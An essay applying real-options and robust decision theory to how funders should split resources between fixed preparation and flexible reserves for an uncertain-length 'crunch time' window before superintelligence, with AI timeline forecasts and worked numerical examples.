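# Real-options reasoning for AI safety preparation when the length of the window is unknown

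## What is the window, and what can be prepared before it opens?

AI safety research tries to make advanced AI systems do what people intend, and to limit the damage when they don't. Much of the planning in the field is now based on the expectation that AI systems will take over most of the work of AI research, progress will speed up, and some months or years later the systems will become too powerful for anyone to correct. The window is the period in between, which many people in the field call crunch time. During it, AI would be strong enough to do a lot of safety work but still weak enough for people to stop, retrain or replace.

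Nobody knows when the window will open or how long it will last, yet people have to commit money and careers to it beforehand. Real options theory, which comes from economics, deals with roughly this kind of decision. A real option is the right, without the obligation, to take a practical step later, such as starting or abandoning a project, and economists use the theory to estimate the value of keeping that step open instead of deciding today. Robust decision-making is a related method for finding plans that do acceptably in every scenario that nobody can rule out. To use either approach here, we first need to describe the window and what people could do before it opens.

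### How long the window might last

Ajeya Cotra gave one of the more detailed accounts of the window on the 80,000 Hours podcast, in an episode recorded in October 2025 and released in February 2026. She led technical AI safety grantmaking at Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) in 2024 and now works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. She thinks that getting from automated AI research to superintelligence (AI far better than any human at nearly everything) would by default take about twelve months. The host, Wiblin, summarised her view as "perhaps a year or less". But she also speaks of a two-year window and a six-year one, so twelve months is probably best read as a central guess with wide uncertainty.

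If nobody intervenes, AI companies will use nearly all of that period's AI labour to build the next, stronger AI. Cotra wants society to redirect as much of it as possible to protective work: aligning the next generation of systems (making them honest and steerable), patching software flaws before attackers find them, detecting new diseases faster, and helping people negotiate. By her reading, the public safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all include some version of this.

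The plan needs a window that somebody notices and that lasts at least six months or a year without extraordinary efforts to slow AI progress. If the jump to superintelligence takes days or weeks, there is no useful AI labour to redirect. The plan could also fail if AIs are brilliant at AI research but poor at everything else, because AI would keep advancing without providing the other labour the plan needs. Cotra guesses that the plan would most likely fail because a company under pressure from competitors has the equivalent of 100,000 very good researchers and puts perhaps 100 of them on safety.

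The window's length also depends partly on people's decisions. Cotra would vote to stretch a one-year transition to ten years or more. At the start of December 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a daily listing of AI news, carried reports that Anthropic had delayed training its next model and set a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement, and that OpenAI had joined the call for a slower pace without making concrete commitments. Fourteen days is short compared with twelve months, but anyone estimating the window's length still has to guess at politics and corporate decisions as well as technology.

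### Two things nobody knows

People use "timelines" to mean the time until any of several different milestones, which Mowshowitz (2026) separates in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Two of these milestones mark the start and end of the window fairly well. The start is when AI has taken over AI research and humans are functionally out of the loop. The end is the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change how things play out. Both the window's opening date and its length are unknown.

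The gap is closely related to the older idea of takeoff speed, the time it takes to get from artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across the board) to superintelligence. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that much of the remaining disagreement about AI risk is now about takeoff speed. Many people who aren't very worried expect AGI within a few years but think the world will change slowly afterwards.

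A plan can fail because of when the window opens or how long it lasts. A five-year programme to train safety researchers fails if the window opens next year, however long it then lasts. An emergency fund whose board meets once a quarter fails if the window lasts two months, even if everyone knew the opening date in advance. Mowshowitz points out that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, but also if it has no fallback should nothing decisive happen in 2027.

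When the window opens and how long it lasts are probably not independent, though. If AI can improve AI very quickly on existing computers, the window opens sooner and is shorter. Short windows would then tend to come early, when the least preparation has been done.

### When it might open

Informed people disagree by decades about when transformative AI will arrive, and many of them say their own estimates are uncertain by decades. The philosopher Toby Ord argued for taking this uncertainty seriously in *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026. Transformative AI generally means AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Ord's working definition is AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median forecast is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years,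 with a 10% chance of arrival sooner and a 10% chance of arrival later.

Ord sets this beside the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a leading figure among those who expect AI early. For AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, Kokotajlo then had a median of 2030 and an 80% interval from 2027 to some point after 2050. The peak of the curve was 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then. So even a famously short forecast kept a tail of more than twenty years. (Neither forecast is quite a date for the window, which opens when AI automates AI research and so perhaps somewhat earlier.)

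Other methods widen the range of estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, reports central estimates in the 2030s from prediction markets and computing-based models, and a median of 2047 from the latest large expert survey.

### How much of the time has gone

As of December 2026, AI already does a substantial share of AI research at the leading companies. By Anthropic's own count for August, its AI model Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's research and development work, up from under 1% in February. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites that count and OpenAI's figures showing that, among its researchers, the heaviest tenth of AI users increased their use of internal coding agents from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000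 over the summer.

The most important outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's performance data, staffing, computing power and employee surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times if one includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't see much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion.

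If overall progress is twice as fast, the researchers themselves must have sped up by much more than that. Cotra (2026) works this out roughly as follows in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

- Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for the total to double.
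- Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and also computing power for experiments. Suppose the two matter equally, so that the rate of discovery goes as √(labour × compute). With no extra compute, labour then has to rise by the square of the speed-up, which gives 4 to 9 times.
- Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, which pushes the figure towards 10.

Cotra calls the result very uncertain, but Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12x. If the acceleration keeps compounding, her naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. In the October 2025 interview, she had expected AI to beat top experts at all remote work in the early 2030s.

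Forecasts changed with the evidence. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported almost no change. In November, after the METR assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now think a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They mean AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than go without it. This forecast supersedes the Kokotajlo distribution that Ord quoted in the spring.

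Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews many of the people involved, would have said earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has seen the same evidence and finds it much less persuasive. In a conversation with Kokotajlo on 27 November, which Patel published in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040.

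Forecasts still span a range of dates, but the earliest are now very close. The window may have already started to open, if it opens gradually, and part of the preparation time is gone. Starting a five-year project now is a bet on later dates like Ord's or Erdil's.

### Fixed preparation and flexible capacity

Most of what people can do in the time that remains is either fixed preparation or flexible capacity. Fixed preparation is work finished before the window opens, for a set purpose and at a cost that can't be recovered. Flexible capacity is money, computing power, staff or legal authority that people hold in reserve and direct once they know more.

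A stockpile of protective equipment and vaccines, one of Cotra's candidates for early work, is fixed preparation. If the danger turns out to be cyberattacks, the stockpile won't help. A new research field, with its supervisors, doctoral students and unfinished theories, is also fixed preparation, as is a law that requires AI companies to publish their best internal test scores every three months. The law serves one purpose, and its supporters can't get back the political effort of passing it if another measure turns out to matter more.

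The clearest example of flexible capacity is a foundation that keeps billions of dollars uncommitted so that it can buy AI labour during the window. Another is a stock of AI chips that the owner rents to ordinary businesses and takes back when needed. Legal authority can work the same way. Rob Wiblin told Cotra on 80,000 Hours that Australia's Productivity Commission, a government agency where he used to work, could demand almost any document from any company in the country but rarely did.

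The two overlap, because a reserve usually includes some fixed preparation. The chips, for example, are of little use unless the owner can also run the latest models on them. That may take a deal with an AI company, which somebody has to negotiate in advance.

### Lead time, activation lag and hazard rate

Lead time is the time from starting a piece of fixed preparation until anyone can use it. Ord puts it at about five years for a book meant to influence policy, which includes planning, getting a contract, writing, the publisher's schedule, and then a year or more before enough people have absorbed the book.

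Activation lag is the matching delay for flexible capacity, and it runs from the opening of the window to the moment the reserve starts doing useful work. For a fire brigade, it would be the minutes between the alarm and the first water. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that a grant at Open Philanthropy could pass through two, three or sometimes four layers of people before approval. She thought a billion-dollar decision would need some other process and did not know what it would look like. Unlike lead time, which uses up the months before the window, activation lag uses up the window itself. A three-month lag takes up a quarter of a twelve-month window and all of a three-month one.

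The hazard rate is the chance that something happens in the next short period, given that it hasn't happened yet. For an old light bulb, it is the chance that the bulb fails this month, given that it still worked this morning. Kokotajlo's older forecast, from spring, shows how this differs from an ordinary probability. Ord divides the forecast by US presidential terms, giving a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% later still. If the current term ends without arrival, only 72% of the original probability remains, so the chance for the next term becomes 35/72, or about 49%. If that term also ends without arrival, the chance for the one after is 13/37, or about 35%. A period without arrival can therefore raise or lower the chance of arrival in the next few years, depending on the shape of the forecast. The same arithmetic applies inside the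 window, where the event is the window's closing.

A funder or government in December 2026 has to plan around these quantities without knowing any of them well. Fixed preparation, if finished, is ready on the first day, but it may serve the wrong purpose. The case for holding resources in reserve is that the window should be a better time to work than the years before it. *Slowing AI*, an older forum post on crunch time, predicts that by then stronger models will help with safety research and it will be clearer what the dangerous systems look like. But reserves have an activation lag, and the window could be very short. The same money and people can't go to both, so the choice is whether to finish more now or hold more in reserve.

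## What gives the option to wait its value?

Business schools usually teach that a firm should invest when a project's net present value is positive, meaning that its expected benefits, discounted to today, exceed its cost. Pindyck (1990) argued in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that this rule is wrong when the firm can't get its money back and could decide later instead. By investing today, the firm gives up the chance to learn something next year that would have changed its mind. The value of that chance is called the option value, and the firm should count it as part of the project's cost. Fixed preparation for the window is an investment of this kind.

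Economists first worked out why waiting has value by studying decisions about wild land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to preserve a natural area or develop it, when development is irreversible and people will learn more about what the area is worth. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) took the case of a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. He showed that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average take irreversible steps too often, even if they don't mind risk.

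In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), McDonald and Siegel extended the idea to the timing of irreversible projects in general. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck brought it to a wide audience with the book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994).

### A factory that can wait

Dixit and Pindyck's best-known example is a factory that costs 1,600 to build and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for 200 today. Next year the price will move to 300 or 100, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10%, so an income of 1 a year forever, starting next year, is worth 10 today.

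Suppose the firm builds now. It sells the first widget for 200. The average price from next year on is still 200, and that income is worth 2,000 today. Subtracting the cost of 1,600 from the total of 2,200 leaves 600, so a firm that follows the business-school rule would build.

If the firm waits a year and the price rises to 300, the factory will be worth 3,300 and building it will gain the firm 1,700, which is 1,545 in today's money. If the price falls to 100, the factory will be worth only 1,100, so the firm won't build it and will keep its 1,600. The two outcomes are equally likely, so waiting is worth half of 1,545, or 773. Building now is worth 600, so the freedom to wait is worth 173.

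We can split the 173 into a cost and a gain. By waiting, the firm misses this year's sale of 200 but saves a year's interest on 1,600, so the net cost of delay is about 55. In return, the firm has an even chance of avoiding a loss of 500 next year, which is worth about 227 today. The difference between the unrounded figures is about 173.

The result holds under quite large changes to the numbers. For a half-size version of the same factory, Pindyck finds that waiting remains better until the chance of a price rise reaches 88%. With even chances, the firm should build the full-size factory at once only if it costs less than about 1,283. Since the factory is worth 2,200 today, its value must be at least about 1.7 times its cost.

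### What has to be true for waiting to pay

Waiting has no value unless the step is irreversible, the outcome is uncertain, and waiting brings information that could change the decision. If we remove any of these conditions from the factory example, building now is the better choice.

| Version of the example | Build now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 600 | 773 |
| The firm can get its full 1,600 back next year | 827 | 773 |
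| The price is certain to stay at 200 | 600 | 545 |
| The price moves, but the firm has to decide next year without seeing it | 600 | 545 |
| The low price is 150 instead of 100 | 850 | 795 |

In the last row, the factory is worth 1,650 at a price of 150. That is still more than it costs, so the firm would build whatever it learned, and waiting would cost it money without changing its decision. A funder makes the same mistake by waiting a year for better AI forecasts if it would pay for the same training programme under any of them.

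Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, points out that delay is valuable only because the firm learns something by waiting, and that this information is valuable only because the firm hasn't yet committed itself.

Waiting can also be irreversible. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of climate policy. A government can't recover the money it spends on cutting emissions, but it also can't reverse the warming it allows while it waits. AI safety has the same problem, because neither the money spent on preparation nor the months before the window opens can be recovered.

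### The bad news principle

If the high price in the factory example is 400 instead of 300, building now is worth 1,100 and waiting is worth 1,273. Both values are much higher than before, but the gap is still 173. If the high price is 300 and the low price is 50 instead of 100, the value of building now falls to 350, the value of waiting stays at 773, and the gap grows to 423.

Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the US Federal Reserve, called this the bad news principle in 1983. Whether to wait depends on how likely the bad outcome is and how bad it would be, because waiting avoids that loss. How good the good outcome might be doesn't affect the decision, since a firm that waits can still build when the good news comes.

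Bernanke wanted to explain why investment collapses in some recessions. In his model, as Stokey (2016) summarises it in *Wait-and-see*, investment opportunities keep arriving. But the conditions that determine their quality change at random dates, and investors learn the new conditions only slowly. In one of his examples, a change always leads to at least one period in which nobody invests.

For a safety funder, the principle means that a large possible benefit isn't by itself a reason to hurry. The funder should look at how much an early commitment would waste if the window turned out to be the wrong kind for it. This reasoning assumes that the good outcome will still be available next year. Stokey's investors are willing to wait because their opportunities will probably still be there. Options that expire need separate treatment.

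### A rule for when to stop waiting

In the factory example, all the uncertainty disappears after a year. Usually news keeps arriving, and a firm that waited for the last of it would never build. McDonald and Siegel therefore let the project's value move by a random percentage in every short period, as in the standard model of share prices. The firm can pay the cost and take the project at any time. Its best policy is to wait until the value reaches a threshold:

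V* = b/(b − 1) × I

Here b is the larger root of the equation

½s²b(b − 1) + (r − d)b − r = 0.

- V is what the finished project would be worth if the firm had it today, and V* is the value of V at which the firm should invest.
- I is the cost, which the firm can't recover.
- s is the volatility, meaning the standard deviation of the yearly percentage changes in V.
- r is the risk-free interest rate.
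- d is what the firm loses each year by not yet owning the project, as a share of V. For someone who could put up a block of flats, it would be the rent.

The threshold comes from comparing the option with the project. While the firm waits, its option is worth aVᵇ, where a is a constant. The equation for b ensures that the option earns the return r. At the threshold, the option must be worth what the firm gets by investing, so aV*ᵇ = V* − I. The two values must also rise at the same rate there, because otherwise the firm could do better by investing slightly earlier or later. This gives baV*ᵇ⁻¹ = 1, or aV*ᵇ = V*/b. Combining the two conditions gives V*/b = V* − I, and solving for V* gives the rule.

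If r and d are both 4%, the middle term of the equation disappears and b(b − 1) = 0.08/s². At a volatility of 20%, b is 2 and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. At 40%, b is about 1.37 and the threshold rises to about 3.7 times the cost. A higher cost of waiting lowers the threshold. If d is 8% and volatility is 20%, the threshold is only about 1.4 times the project's cost.

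These assumptions are not extreme. The published version of the paper, McDonald and Siegel (1986), also reports that for reasonable numbers a firm should wait until benefits are twice the cost. The right to invest in a project can be valuable even when the project's benefits only equal its cost. In one of the paper's cases, with a volatility of about 14%, that right is worth 25 cents for every dollar the project would cost.

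Uncertainty makes options more valuable and also makes people slower to use them. Pindyck thinks this explains what oil companies did in the mid-1980s, after oil prices had fallen and become harder to predict. The companies paid more than ever for offshore drilling rights but spent less on developing the fields.

There is some evidence that firms behave as the theory predicts. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* compared the theory with Canadian copper mines' decisions to add capacity. It rejected the plain net present value rule and found that the option model explained both the size and the timing of the investments fairly well.

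It is less clear how much option value matters compared with other considerations. The OECD chapter describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions, such as how to count the benefits to other countries. The same could easily be true in AI safety. If nobody knows within a factor of ten how much good a project would do, improving that estimate is probably more useful than refining the option value.

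### Two meanings of option value

Economists use "option value" for at least two different quantities, and confusing them can lead to the wrong decision. Traeger (2013) defines both exactly in *What's the Option?*.

Real option value, which comes from Dixit and Pindyck, is how much better a firm does when it can invest now or later, learning in between, than when it has to invest now or never. This assumes the firm chooses as well as it can in both cases. In the factory example, the real option value is 173.

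The concept of quasi-option value comes from Arrow, Fisher, Henry and a later paper by Michael Hanemann. It takes the delay as given and measures only the value that learning adds. If the firm waits a year, its position is worth 545 if it learns nothing and 773 if it learns the price. The quasi-option value is the difference, about 227, which *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) also calculates.

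Fisher had argued that the two option values were the same. Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found flaws in his proof. They showed that real option value also includes the gain or loss from the delay itself, which for the factory is a loss of about 55.

The firm should wait if the real option value is positive, but a positive quasi-option value isn't enough on its own to justify waiting. Suppose the factory costs 1,200 and building it now is worth 1,000 net of that cost. Waiting is worth 955, of which about 45 comes from learning. The quasi-option value is therefore about 45, but the real option value is zero because waiting is worth less than building now, so the firm should build now.

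Someone who argues for delaying a safety project because "there is option value in waiting" needs to show that what they would learn is worth more than what would be lost by delaying. It isn't enough to show that they would learn something useful, because that is nearly always true.

### Staging, expanding, switching and abandoning

Waiting is the simplest real option. The online guide *Real Options Valuation* also lists staging a project, expanding it, switching between alternatives and abandoning it.

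Staging means paying for one part of a project, looking at the result and then deciding whether to pay for the next, as drug companies do with trials. In *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, Majd and Pindyck modelled projects that take years and earn nothing until complete, but where the firm can change its spending as information comes in. A fixed budget for the whole project is a poor guide to its value in such cases.

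The first stage can also produce information that waiting wouldn't. In a study of nuclear power plants under construction in the 1980s, Pindyck distinguished two kinds of uncertainty. A builder finds out how hard a plant is to build only by building it, whereas changes in outside conditions, such as the price of materials, become clear whether or not anyone builds. The first kind gives a firm a reason to start, as Tsekrekos (2002) notes in *Investment and Abandonment Under Economic and Implementation Uncertainty*, while the second gives it a reason to wait. Safety research has both kinds. Somebody has to try a monitoring method to find out whether it works on today's models, but people can find out when AI will automate most AI research by waiting.

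An option to expand is the right to pay more later for a larger version. A small safety institute might be poor value in its first year and still be worth founding if setting up a large one from scratch would take two years. Zhao's lecture slides, *Real Options and Environmental Economics*, make the general point that early steps deserve more support when they create flexibility later and less when they use it up.

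An investor choosing between two projects may wait even when either would be worth starting on its own. Décamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve (2003), in *Irreversible Investment in Alternative Projects*, consider an investor who can build a cheap gas plant or a larger, more expensive nuclear one, and who can later pay to switch from gas to nuclear. At low electricity prices the gas plant may be the right choice, and at high prices the nuclear plant is. In between there can be a range of prices where the investor should wait, though either plant alone would be worth building. If the price then falls to the bottom of that range, the investor builds the gas plant, because the fall has settled which plant to build. A funder who can't decide between two safety programmes may be in a similar position.

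The option to abandon a project reduces the need to wait before starting it. If the firm in the factory example could sell the factory next year for about 1,480, building now would be as good as waiting. This is a reason to prefer preparation that keeps some resale value, such as computer chips, over equally useful preparation that doesn't.

The decision to abandon a project has its own threshold. Suppose a project costs 100 a year to run, 500 to start and 250 to close, with interest at 4%. Without uncertainty, the firm would start once revenue reached 120 a year (100 plus interest on 500) and stop once it fell to 90 (100 minus interest on 250). Uncertainty about future revenue moves the two thresholds further apart. The firm waits longer before starting and, once started, tolerates larger losses before closing, because revenue might recover and restarting would cost another 500. Managers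 who continue a programme after the original case for it has gone therefore aren't necessarily being irrational.

### What doesn't carry over from finance

Financial traders can price an option without deciding how much they dislike risk. Pindyck shows how this would work for the factory. An investor holds the option to build and also borrows 8.5 widgets, sells them today and must buy them back next year. If the widget price goes to 300, the option is worth 1,700 and the widgets cost 2,550 to buy back. If it goes to 100, the option is worth nothing and the widgets cost 850. The combined position is worth minus 850 in both cases, so it carries no risk and has to earn the risk-free rate of 10%. After allowing for the fee for borrowing the widgets, this gives an option value of 773, the same as before.

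The method needs a traded asset whose price moves exactly with the value of the project. Shares in AI companies respond to AI progress, but no traded asset rises in price when a safety technique becomes more likely to prevent a catastrophe.

Without such an asset, as Pindyck says, no theory gives the correct discount rate, so the planner has to choose one. That choice can determine whether waiting is worthwhile. At 5% interest instead of 10%, the factory is worth 2,100 even at the low price, so the firm should build at once.

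The payoff also differs. A factory produces money, and its owner can see roughly what it is worth, but a safety project changes the probability of avoiding disaster, which nobody can observe, even afterwards. If no disaster happens, the project may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. A probability also can't go above 100%, whereas the threshold formula assumes a value that can keep doubling. So there is no good reason to require a safety project to be worth 2 or 3.7 times its cost. It seems safer to apply only the general lessons that larger avoidable losses favour waiting and greater harm from delay favours starting.

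The safety case is simpler in one respect, because a planner who only wants to minimise the probability of disaster doesn't need to adjust for risk. That planner should be indifferent between cutting the probability by one percentage point for certain and having an even chance of cutting it by two.

Decision trees still work without a market, and so does dynamic programming, which solves a series of decisions backwards from the last one. In the OECD chapter's example, the owner of a forest can preserve it or clear it for farming. Clearing it next year yields 140. Preserving it yields a total of 320 if the forest turns out to be very valuable and 60 if it turns out to have little value. An owner who waits will therefore get 320 or 140, while one who commits today to preserving the forest forever will get 320 or 60. To value waiting, the owner picks the better choice at the end of each branch,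 averages over the branches using their probabilities, and compares the result with clearing the forest today.

The payoffs in a tree like this can be measured in percentage points of disaster risk avoided instead of money. The planner has to supply the probabilities and payoffs, and for AI safety most of those are guesses. Unlike the factory example, the tree also has to show that the option to prepare runs out when the window opens and that some preparation takes years to finish.

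## What is flexible capacity worth when the window may be short or long?

A call option on a share is the right to buy the share on a later date at a price agreed today, called the strike price. If the strike price is 100 and the share trades at 130 on that date, the right is worth 30. If the share trades at 80, the right is worth nothing because nobody would use it.

Flexible capacity pays off in much the same way. A reserve of staff or computer chips does nothing useful during the activation lag, and then it works until the window closes. Its output is proportional to

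max(T − a, 0)

where T is the window length in months, a is the activation lag, and "max" means the larger of the two numbers. The window length takes the place of the share price, and the lag takes the place of the strike price. The cost of holding this option is the fixed preparation that the same budget would have bought.

Traders pay more for a call option when the share price is volatile, because the holder gains from every rise above the strike price but loses nothing more as the price falls further below it. Uncertainty about the window's length can raise the value of flexible capacity in the same way. If the reserve starts work after a lag of 6 months, a window certain to last 12 months leaves 6 months of work. If the window is equally likely to last 3 or 21 months, its average length is still 12 months, but the reserve works for either 0 or 15 months, an average of 7.5. The average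 rises because the shorter window ends before the lag does, and the reserve can't work for less than 0 months. If the two possible lengths were 9 and 15 months, both longer than the lag, the average would stay at 6.

So uncertainty about the window's length can raise the average output of a reserve. But the average of 7.5 includes an even chance of getting nothing, and a planner trying to prevent a disaster may care about that risk much more than an investor would.

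### A worked example

The numbers in this example are an illustration, not an estimate.

- The window lasts 3, 12 or 36 months, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.
- The planner has one unit of budget and can split it in any proportion.
- A unit spent on fixed preparation yields 6 units of work, all of it ready when the window opens.
- A unit held as flexible capacity yields 1 unit of work a month once the activation lag is over.
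- If the total work done is W, the chance of success is W/(W + 10).

In the last line, work has diminishing returns. The first 10 units raise the chance of success from zero to 50%, the next 10 to 67%, and another 10 to 75%.

With an activation lag of 6 months, three ways of splitting the budget compare as follows.

| Split | Work in a 3-month window | Work in a 12-month window | Work in a 36-month window | Average work | Chance of success |
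|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fixed | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0.375 |
| All flexible | 0 | 6 | 30 | 8.4 | 0.300 |
| 80% fixed, 20% flexible | 4.8 | 6 | 10.8 | 6.5 | 0.384 |

The all-flexible plan does 40% more work on average than the all-fixed plan, but its overall chance of success is clearly lower. It does 24 more units of work in the long window, which raises the chance of success there from 37.5% to 75%, and 6 fewer in the short window, which lowers the chance there from 37.5% to zero. The gain and the loss are the same size, but the short window is twice as likely as the long one.

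The best plan includes a small reserve. If the whole budget is fixed, the planner has 6 units of work in every window, so one more unit is worth the same in each and only the average matters. Moving a little money into the reserve then loses work at a rate of 6 and gains it at a rate of 8.4. As more money moves, the short window has less work in it, and each further unit lost there matters more. The gains and losses balance when the reserve is about 20% of the budget.

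By the same reasoning, some reserve is worth holding in this example whenever its average output is higher than that of fixed preparation, but diminishing returns limit how large the reserve should be.

A planner who used only the average window length would get this badly wrong. The average is 13.2 months, which leaves 7.2 months of work after the lag. That looks better than 6, so the planner would hold everything in reserve and expect a 42% chance of success. The real chance would be 30%. (Henry's road planners made the same kind of mistake when they replaced an uncertain future with its average.)

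The best mix beats the all-fixed plan by less than one percentage point. With a lag this long, the exact split hardly matters as long as the planner doesn't put nearly everything into the reserve.

### What a shorter lag is worth

The picture changes a lot if the reserve can start sooner.

| Activation lag | Average work, all flexible | Chance of success, all flexible | Best share to fix | Chance of success, best mix |
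|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 | 0.467 | 0% | 0.467 |
| 1 month | 12.2 | 0.432 | 27% | 0.437 |
| 2 months | 11.2 | 0.391 | 49% | 0.415 |
| 4 months | 9.6 | 0.330 | 69% | 0.393 |
| 6 months | 8.4 | 0.300 | 80% | 0.384 |
| 10 months | 6.0 | 0.211 | 100% | 0.375 |

With a lag of 2 months, the best plan is about half fixed and half flexible. Cutting the lag from 6 months to 2 is worth about 3 percentage points, so the planner could spend up to about 13% of the whole budget on this and still benefit.

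Removing the last months of lag adds the most value. Cutting the lag from 6 months to 4 adds only about 1 point, while cutting it from 2 months to none adds more than 5. Once the lag is below 3 months, the reserve starts to contribute in the short window, where there is the least work and each unit counts most. Measures that remove only part of the lag may therefore look disappointing until the rest is removed.

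Money spent on shortening the lag is itself fixed preparation, because it buys contracts, tested software and agreed procedures that have little use except to make the reserve faster to deploy.

*Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, an early 2025 forum post that sets out a strategy for an imaginary AI company, considers a case in which AI assistance makes safety research ten times faster for 8 months. That period would hold about six years' worth of ordinary progress, so each month of lag would lose ten months' worth. The post predicts that companies would waste much of this help if it arrived suddenly, because very few people have worked out how to judge the quality of safety research done by an AI. It recommends preparing by improving methods for judging that research, building reliable records of what AI agents do on a company's servers, and giving human overseers better tools.

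The formula is too simple in at least two ways, with opposite effects. AI systems would keep improving during the window, so a month of work near the end should be worth more than a month near the beginning. But some work doesn't go faster with more labour. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that a deep theoretical problem may need several insights in a row, and a hundred AIs working in parallel can't look for the second insight until they have the first. She also expects that a US-China agreement would require people from both countries to meet and decide, however good the AI-written draft was.

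### Forms of flexible capacity

Money is the easiest reserve to hold. It needs no maintenance and can grow if invested, particularly in AI companies. In the Forethought podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson make the case for spending most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion (the period when AI rapidly improves AI) rather than before it.

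In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Carol N (2026) says that a draft by MacAskill suggested a large donor might give away 5% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, and argues for 30–50% instead. One reason is that new organisations need time to work out what to do and to earn trust. Donors also need practice, because going quickly from small grants to enormous ones tends not to work well. In the worked example's terms, cash has a very long lag when there are no competent organisations to give it to.

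MacAskill may not disagree with spending to shorten the lag. Carol N quotes him as expecting that the best use of money now will often be whatever lets a donor give more, faster and more effectively at the crucial time.

Cash also fits the call-option formula less well than chips or staff do. A chip keeps working for as long as the window lasts, but a donor can spend a dollar only once, so an unusually long window adds less to the value of a cash reserve unless the price of AI labour is falling quickly.

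People who can direct AI safety funding currently seem scarcer than the funding itself. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 post recruiting for Coefficient Giving, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over several years, with most of the money waiting for guidance from a tiny number of advisers. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists the main funders' staff and expected 2026 spending, which works out to about $14 million per staff member at Coefficient Giving and about $27 million at Longview Philanthropy. The OpenAI Foundation expected to give away $250 million with two people.

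Large funders can speed up, though. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation committed $352 million to AI safety, security and field-building in August, about as much as in all of 2025. It did so after spending a year and a half changing how it works.

General-purpose staff are another form of reserve. They offer flexibility when a planner doesn't know which problems will matter most, an uncertainty the worked example leaves out by treating all work as alike. *Investment Strategies for Flexible Resources* (Van Mieghem, 1998) studies this kind of uncertainty in manufacturing. It considers a firm that makes two products and must buy its machines before it knows the demand for either. Some machines can make only one product, and others can make both but cost more.

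Many people would expect the flexible machines to be useless if demand for the two products always rises and falls together, because there is never a slack product to take capacity from. Van Mieghem shows that they can still be worth buying. A small case with invented numbers shows how:

- The two products earn 6 and 4 per unit, and customers want either 100 of each or 200 of each, with equal chances.
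- Capacity for one unit costs 3.5 if it is dedicated to one product and 4 if it is flexible.
- With dedicated machines only, the best average profit is 300. With flexible machines only, it is also 300.
- With 100 units of dedicated capacity for the better product and 100 units of flexible capacity, the average profit is 350. When demand is high, the flexible machines switch to the product that earns 6.

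By the same logic, a safety engineer who can work on several problems may be worth extra pay. In a bad window, cyberattacks and misbehaving AI models might well get worse together, and the engineer could still move to whichever was more urgent. This is a reason to hold somewhat more flexible capacity than the worked example suggests, though it is hard to say how much more.

Cotra suggests owning AI chips and renting them out until the window opens, because the price of computing could rise steeply just when a funder needs it. The rent should cover at least part of the upkeep, but chips become outdated, and the owner has to keep replacing them if the window is slow to open.

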